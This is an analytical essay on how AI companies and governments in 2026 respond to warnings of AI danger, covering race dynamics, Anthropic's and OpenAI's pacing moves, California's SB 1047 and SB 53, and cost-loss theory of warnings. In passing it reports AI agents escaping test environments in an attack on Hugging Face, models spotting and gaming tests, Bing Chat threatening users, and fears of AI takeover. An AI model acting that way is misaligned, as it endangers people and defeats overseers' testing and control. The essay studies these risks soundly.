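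Anthropic has held back alone before. In the summer of 2022 it finished training its first Claude chatbot and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Time's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* says holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars but earned it credibility among people worried about AI. Amodei told the magazine he suspected it had been the right thing to do, but that it wasn't "totally clear-cut".

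### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

AI companies issue many of the warnings about AI themselves, whereas asbestos and tobacco companies played down warnings from outsiders. In late July more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. They feared that AI systems might start designing their successors faster than people could understand or control. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone.

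Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He said Anthropic feels compelled to race because it believes that otherwise someone less careful will get there first.

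Firms may carry on because they do not believe the warnings. Coxon's remark that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes is consistent with this, though it is only one former employee's impression. The explanation fits Anthropic much less well. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. A company that doubted the danger would probably not employ someone who said this in public.

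Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet.

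Amodei also explained why he had not wanted to slow down in 2023, when others proposed a pause. He said models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong.

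Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access much like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow it down. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this split, in which a company accepts scrutiny alone but asks others to join it in slowing down. American competition law is another obstacle, since Amodei says rivals would need an exemption to discuss limits with each other.

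Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. So even a company that has pushed hard for faster progress can still take a costly precaution despite competition.

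In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is an example of one company following another. But Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field.

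Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He also wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. He therefore accepts the warning but thinks Anthropic can probably control the danger. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that he has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That motive is real, but it does not show that Amodei is wrong. The belief that a less careful rival would otherwise win deserves more suspicion, because every company in a race can believe this about the others.

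### The dispute over Anthropic

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause development if its models became more capable than it could keep safe. It removed that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others moved fast. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts that logic and finds its soundness alarming, because it means a company can drop a promise without anyone lying or acting irrationally.

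Kaplan's reason and the form of the new policy are both direct evidence for the competitive explanation. As Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants everyone to have to do. The November essay shows a similar gap. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, but it asked Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

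Competition may not explain every change to firms' safety commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a new level of safeguards without having fully defined the next level, though its 2023 policy had promised to do so first. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Defining a safety level in advance takes work, but a firm can do it without losing much of its lead, so it is harder to blame competition for this change.

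On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people have signed, including Nobel laureates and advocates of both slower and faster AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* says that Anthropic has pursued recursive self-improvement more aggressively than any other company while warning that it might lead to a loss of human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and says that people in AI safety hesitate to criticise Anthropic because its leaders fund much of their field. Some signatories had interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI.

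Amodei had answered similar criticism earlier with a list of choices that lost Anthropic money or part of its lead. The company had held back its Mythos model, supported a California safety law, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices set the company back but thinks circumstances forced several of them. The two lists are consistent, because a company can accept losses from many precautions and still refuse the one that would let its rivals overtake it.

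METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

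METR's conclusion gives Anthropic some support for now, but little for the future. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do much harm, making them more capable makes them less safe unless the safeguards improve too. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NASA's engineers flew much the same booster joint each time, but an AI company's safety record comes from models it has already replaced with stronger ones.

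### Is the fear good for business?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve "regulatory capture", or rules that would favour it over its competitors. The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged Anthropic's leaders sincere. The experts, analysts and former government evaluators interviewed for Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) thought that both companies were using their warnings to win public favour and shape the rules for their own industry. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

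Anthropic's share offering provides some of the best evidence for the marketing explanation. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Amodei had told the public in September that the same process could outrun people's ability to control AI. Both statements may be true, but each audience heard more about the side likely to appeal to it.

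Anthropic also announced one precaution twice. Its filing of 26 October listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei wrote in an essay that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss, though some had to buy then regardless because a major index was adding the company.

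Other facts are hard to explain as marketing. Companies gain little from reporting that their products hacked strangers, and Google disclosed its incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned with a complaint about careless working habits. Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is not especially worried about extinction. Robinson's complaint makes OpenAI look badly run rather than making its products look all-powerful. Marketing may also explain when and how a company talks about danger, but competition and the prospect of enormous profits better explain why it keeps building.

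The training delay did set Anthropic back. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to working on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But it continued smaller-scale research, which will recover some of the lost time. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't confirm how much it changed. The embedded evaluators might be able to. Amodei has promised that they can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company won't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

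## Why do governments wait for stronger evidence?

Several heads of AI companies have asked governments to slow the whole industry down, because no company wants to slow down alone. A government that agreed would be accountable for any resulting delay in jobs, profits and medical advances. If the slowdown prevented a catastrophe, voters would notice nothing unusual.

### What voters reward

Politicians face a similar choice with natural disasters, which happen often enough for researchers to measure how voters react. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that Americans reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared votes, federal spending and disaster damage in counties across the country at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They based their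 estimates on changes within each county, after removing national swings between elections.

When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term and the president could easily have claimed credit for it.

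Yet preparedness worked. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. To value later cycles too, they allowed for 4% annual interest and for defences losing 6% of their value each year, which come to about 17% and 26% over four years:

$7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle figure. It is also an average, so if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects, the next one would save less.

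On these figures, a president who spent $27 million on relief would win about 1,000 votes. Spending the same amount on preparedness would win none, but would prevent about $200 million of damage in one cycle. Actual spending favored relief, the option that wins votes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters want from how they voted, whereas Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly in a survey reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. Of the 2,932 Americans surveyed in 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. More people still preferred prevention after reading arguments for relief, and even Trump voters and people who distrusted the government preferred it. Although it is easy to favour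 prevention in a survey, disaster prevention measures also passed as often as other measures on real ballots.

Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would reward prevention if they heard about it, but news outlets cover rescues instead. Their paper also cites research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Alternatively, voters may respond to money paid directly to them, which preparedness rarely provides. Healy and Malhotra found that relief won votes only when it was paid to individuals, not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Either way, politicians seeking re-election have little to gain from prevention that gets little attention.

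The incentives look similar for AI, though the comparison is loose because floods recur and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but other issues mattered more to voters in the autumn of 2026. A politician can ignore the danger from AI and lose few votes, even among people who believe the danger is real.

### Hearing a warning without being persuaded

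Officials may also receive a warning, understand it and remain unconvinced. *Warning about War*, by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, compares how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations responded to warnings about Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. It treats a warning as an attempt at persuasion, which has to change what officials think and then what they do.

Ministers hear warnings constantly, usually along with a request for money, while an expert on one country seldom comes across one. Meyer writes that officials therefore learn to look for what the person making a claim stands to gain. They are readier to believe someone they have met, who has been right before and who shares their political outlook. In foreign affairs, they often trust secret intelligence from human sources more than an expert's reading of public information. These habits protect officials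 from manipulation, but they also give people with good connections an advantage over those who know more about the subject.

Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks suspected self-interest behind Amodei's November plan for regulating AI and called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, but it is no reason to reject the same warning from Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023.

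Officials may believe a warning and still not act on it, because it competes with other warnings for limited resources. A foreign ministry might receive 30 credible warnings of conflict a year but have enough diplomats for only three preventive missions, so it would have to pass over 27 of them. If five wars followed, investigators would find an ignored warning for most of them, and each would look like negligence, even though the ministry did not have enough diplomats to act on every warning.

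Officials are also more receptive when a warning comes with something they can do. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a team at Imperial College London influenced the British government partly because its model showed how deaths might change under different policies. Advisers may lose credibility if they propose a policy that ministers consider impossible, but if they propose only easy policies, they may leave out the one that would work. Recent experience can also make officials more receptive. According to Meyer, governments acted early to prevent ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001 because they had just learned from Kosovo what could happen.

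This problem is severe for warnings about AI takeover. An official who is sure that China would never agree to the temporary ban Jacob Coxon has suggested may dismiss the danger as well as the ban. Similarly, Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment doubted global warming more when the proposed remedy was regulation.

### The evidence dilemma

Some governments wait because they do not know which measures would work. After a summit in Britain in 2023, governments commissioned a regular scientific review of AI risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on limited evidence may choose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave it unprepared. If AI improves in a sudden leap, it may then be too late to reduce the risk at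 all.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that early measures could do harm and that ineffective ones could become entrenched.

Waiting also helps only if better evidence arrives in time. Bengio and colleagues found that AI models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Evidence goes out of date quickly. Their review covered work published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems then lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. A minister relying on the review would not have known that agents could break out of a test environment in practice, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack did not meet the review's definition of a loss of control, in which nobody has a clear way to regain control.

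Legislation adds to the delay. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. A government that begins drafting a law when the evidence becomes convincing may need years to put it into force.

The 2025 edition mentions two kinds of rule that might ease the dilemma. Under one, a company agrees in advance to take specific precautions if evidence of a danger appears. Under the other, it must provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because the first rule lets the company go ahead and the second makes it wait.

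Researchers at Google DeepMind write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when the harm could be severe. They still defer work on some risks until more is known about the abilities that would create them. This saves effort on problems that may never arise, but it is safe only if those abilities develop slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

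### Does demanding evidence cause delay?

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that American administrations with sharply different views on regulation have told agencies to base their decisions on evidence. The disagreement is about what counts as evidence and how much of it a government needs before it acts.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can stop a government from ever getting the evidence it wants, because AI companies hold much of it. A regulator that needs proof of danger before it can demand a company's records will wait indefinitely if the proof is in those records. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report explaining the technical and managerial choices behind them.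 Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, since an injured customer's lawyer could use the documents in court.

The evidence that does become public may also be unrepresentative. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies pay for or carry out much of the research, and that some harms are easier to measure than others. A researcher can count a chatbot's insults in an afternoon, but would need years to find out whether it changes how people vote.

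Casper and colleagues quote three calls for more evidence and ask readers to guess who made each one. One comes from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing an AI bill in California. The three are hard to tell apart. They show that people can use a demand for evidence to delay action on a real danger, but the same demand can also be right. Someone who opposed the warning labels on saccharin in 1977 could have said much the same, and later research would have supported them.

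Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner because they provide information.

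Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, and China and South Korea three each. The United States, Britain and Canada had each fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI safety.

They call the risk of imposing unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which may be true for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A bigger risk is that the paperwork reassures people without informing them. METR, for example, became more critical of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples withheld from the public. Disclosure rules therefore need to give someone outside the company access to unflattering information.

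Many researchers who call for evidence-based policy want similar measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, a system for reporting harm, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside testers. Testers need protection because they have to try to get round a model's safeguards, which many companies' terms of service forbid.

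Bommasani and colleagues also reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The example supports the principle, but the case for AI is harder to make because no theory of AI takeover is as well tested as nuclear physics.

Casper and colleagues had criticised several of the same researchers for an earlier article that set vague goals and did not disclose five authors' ties to industry. But the two groups now largely agree on process regulation. It is harder to decide how much evidence should justify a substantive limit, such as blocking a model's release.

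### California says no, then yes

California has considered both kinds of regulation. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to shut their models down. It would also have made them liable for some harms.

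Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him agreeing with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, but refusing to accept a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI can do. He added in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law covering only the largest models could give people a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it might hold back useful innovation. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener complained that Newsom had called the risks urgent while insisting on caution, and denied that the bill lacked evidence.

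Newsom asked three academics to advise the state, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill and co-founded an AI company. In the resulting report, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence of some risks had grown since the veto. Anthropic, for example, had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of causing mass casualties.

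In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which drew on the report's recommendations. The table compares the main requirements of the two bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and send it to the attorney general | Publish one and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
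| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties | Forbidden | Not forbidden, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |

The study Newsom asked for led to a law, SB 53, within a year, so his demand for evidence was more than an excuse for doing nothing. But SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's process rules and dropped the substantive ones, even though the evidence of danger had grown. Its main duties also apply only to large developers of very large models. Newsom had objected to that feature of SB 1047, so the objection was probably not the deciding reason for his veto. The cost to industry is a more likely explanation, because the two bills differ most in cost.

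### Washington's words and actions

In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that American companies had to be free to innovate. He rejected the company leaders' September 2026 call for a slowdown and has called the warnings a hoax.

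His administration's actions in the summer of 2026 looked very different. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

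Taking two leading products off the market for 19 days is a stronger intervention than anything in SB 53. In June the administration seemed to take the warnings very seriously, although its statements about AI suggest that it gives them no weight.

The two are consistent if the administration believes some warnings and not others. Export controls exist to keep dangerous technology away from foreign adversaries, so using them suggests a government worries about who has a powerful model. It is little evidence of whether the government thinks a model could escape everyone's control. The actions are also politically easier than a slowdown, because officials can delay one company's product for a few weeks without holding back the whole industry.

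Competition with China is a reason not to slow down alone, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A president could accept Christiano's warning and still fear that China would build the same systems first. Calling the warnings a hoax, by contrast, is a claim about the evidence. Politicians have a motive to conflate the two, because racing to build AI is easier to defend if AI is harmless.

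The arrangement may also produce less evidence than it could. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that the administration was withholding this information in early November. Officials may learn a lot from early access to models, but Congress, other governments and outside researchers cannot check their conclusions.

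### Europe's law and China's essay

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI by law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. But the EU also worries about losing innovation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, partly to help European companies compete.

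The Commission may first use the new powers to investigate the agents that escaped during tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

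If those lawyers are right, Europe's experience illustrates the risk of acting early that Bengio and colleagues describe. Legislators focused on commercial products, which were causing the harm they could see, and left research alone to protect innovation. But the most alarming incidents so far happened during testing. Still, the law gave the Commission powers, officials and a channel for questions, whereas a government with no law would have had to write one first. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies about their containment and testing.

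In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most capable models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

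The essay is not government policy, and publishing it required little sacrifice. China's best models are some months behind America's, so a worldwide slowdown would hurt the leading American companies more than Chinese ones. But the essay weakens the argument for racing that China's leaders do not recognise the danger and so could never agree to limits. China's existing AI rules deal mostly with registering algorithms and controlling and labelling what they produce. On 3 November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Those laws and standards would be a better guide to how seriously Beijing takes the warning.

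## How should the cost of each error change the point at which to act?

A government can act on a warning without thinking it is probably right. How likely the harm has to be to justify acting depends on what protection costs and how much loss it would prevent. Meteorologists have analysed weather warnings in this way since the 1920s.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L. Someone who protects pays C whether or not the danger comes. Someone who does nothing pays L if it comes and nothing otherwise. If the probability of the danger is p, doing nothing therefore costs pL on average. Protection is cheaper when C is less than pL, or

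p > C/L

The cost-loss ratio, C/L, is therefore also the action threshold.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to the hillside, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. So C is $60 and L is $600, and the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

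A boy who follows this rule perfectly may still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose he hears a rustle on 100 evenings, and each time there is a 20% chance of a wolf. He calls the villagers every time, at a total cost of $6,000, and on about 80 evenings they find nothing. On the other 20, they save sheep worth $12,000 in total. If the chance were just above 10% each time, about 90 of the 100 alarms would be false and the villagers would roughly break even. A post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet similarly argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack.

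The rule also helps in judging the American swine flu programme of 1976. Sencer's plan was expected to cost about $135 million, and the 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If another pandemic would have done the same damage, vaccination was worth its price at any probability above about 3.5%. The programme actually cost over $220 million, including lawsuits, which would raise the threshold to nearly 6%. Officials could therefore have thought a pandemic unlikely and still been right to prepare for one.

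That calculation assumes that the vaccine would have prevented the whole loss, which few precautions do. If protection removes only a fraction e of the loss, someone who acts pays C and still faces the rest of the risk. Acting is cheaper when

C + (1 − e)pL < pL, or p > C/(eL)

If the villagers would save only half the sheep, the boy's threshold rises from 10% to 20%. If they would usually arrive too late and save only 5% of the sheep, it rises to 200%, so he should never call. Two officials who agree about the danger from AI can therefore disagree about a policy because one expects it to halve the risk and the other expects it to do almost nothing.

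An alarm can also be so sensitive that it is useless. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, give a formula for an alarm's value to someone who wants the lowest average cost. With their stakes, protection costs $5 and the danger would cost $20. If the danger has a 10% probability, a person without an alarm should do nothing, and will lose $2 on average. Suppose an alarm sounds for 90% of real dangers but also in 30% of safe cases. Its owner would, on average, spend $1.80 on protection and lose $0.20 to missed dangers, for the same total of $2. An alarm that caught only 60% of dangers but sounded in just 5% of safe cases would cut the average cost to about $1.33.

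### When people stop responding

These calculations assume that people respond to every warning. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a blowout killed 11 workers in 2010, the general alarm was off because those in charge did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. Paté-Cornell (1986) built a model of warning systems in which people's response depends on their memory of earlier alerts.

Roulston and Smith use a simpler model. A forecaster warns whenever the probability of danger is above a threshold w. The forecasts are reliable, so events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and they are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If c is the cost-loss ratio and q is the share of people who respond to a warning, the average cost, as a fraction of L, is

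J = 1/2 + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2

The 1/2 is the average loss if nobody ever acts, because the average probability is 50%. The forecaster issues warnings in a fraction 1 − w of cases, and the middle term is what people spend on responding to them. The last term, q(1 − w²)/2, is the loss they avoid by responding. It is the product of q, the fraction 1 − w, and the average probability in the cases with warnings, which is (1 + w)/2.

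If q stays the same whatever the threshold, J is lowest when w = c, which is the ordinary rule. But people may respond less when more of the warnings are false. Roulston and Smith make the simple assumption that q = w, so a forecaster who warns at 10% gets a response from only 10% of people. Then

J = 1/2 + cw(1 − w) − w(1 − w²)/2

dJ/dw = c − 2cw − 1/2 + 3w²/2

When protection is almost free, c is close to zero and the slope is zero at w² = 1/3. The best threshold is therefore about 58%, although the ordinary rule gives one near zero. For the shepherd, whose cost-loss ratio is 10%, the best threshold is 59%.

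The table shows why. Each row gives the result of one threshold under these assumptions.

| Warn above | False alarms, as a share of warnings | People who respond | Share of all losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 21% | 58% | 38% |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | 29% |

A forecaster with a low threshold warns of nearly every danger, but hardly anyone listens. Setting the threshold high enough that most people listen means giving no warning of many real dangers. Britain's Met Office used a threshold of about 60% for early warnings of severe weather. That seems far too high under the ordinary rule, but Roulston and Smith suggest it might be justified because people don't always act on warnings.

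The 58% figure is not a reliable guide to warnings about AI, because it depends on an assumption that Roulston and Smith chose for its simplicity. They also tried a more general model, in which response could fall more gently or more steeply as false alarms increased, and high forecast probabilities could be rare. When protection cost 1% of the loss, forecast probabilities were spread almost evenly and false alarms put people off only slightly, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it more than halved the average cost. But when dangers were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because such people respond only to near-certainty, which a forecaster can seldom offer. An AI takeover is more like these rare dangers. It is also unclear how much false alarms reduce response in practice, and the study of evacuations before Hurricane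 Bertha found no such effect.

Roulston and Smith would rather forecasters published probabilities and let each person decide whether to act. A forecaster who can only warn or not warn has to guess how much people stand to lose and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

### Changing the threshold or the probability

Someone who fears misses may be tempted to exaggerate the probability of harm. Suppose the true chance of a wolf is 4% and the villagers' threshold for acting is 10%, so they should stay at home. The boy reports 12% to be safe. The villagers run out and spend $60 to avoid an average loss of $24, or 2.5 times as much as the protection is worth.

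The value of the sheep had already lowered the threshold to 10%, and the boy counted it again when he raised the probability. If he triples every probability, the villagers will in effect act at 3.3%, which would be right only if the three sheep were worth $1,800.

The exaggeration also misleads people with other thresholds. A farmer whose cost-loss ratio is 5% will act on the boy's 12% when he shouldn't. Villagers who keep records will find that wolves come on only 4% of the evenings when the boy says 12%, and they may then divide his next forecast by three, even if it is honest. Forecasters who believe 15% but report 5%, for fear of looking alarmist, make the opposite mistake, and the villagers stay home when they should respond.

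Extinction is bad enough to justify acting on a 5% chance of it, without calling that chance 20%. People will still misunderstand honest forecasters. In Spartz (2022), *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and decide that the boy's probabilities are wrong, although a correct 5% forecast should turn up no wolf 19 times out of 20.

### Should scientists consider the cost of being wrong?

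Philosophers have a related dispute about scientists. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required before they ruled out an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered this.

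Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet to inject pet monkeys but not for a doctor to inject children. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe, or unsafe, will mislead one of them. If the scientist instead tells both the probability that it is safe, each can apply their own threshold.

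Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 4% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 4%, and must have decided that the evidence for that was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

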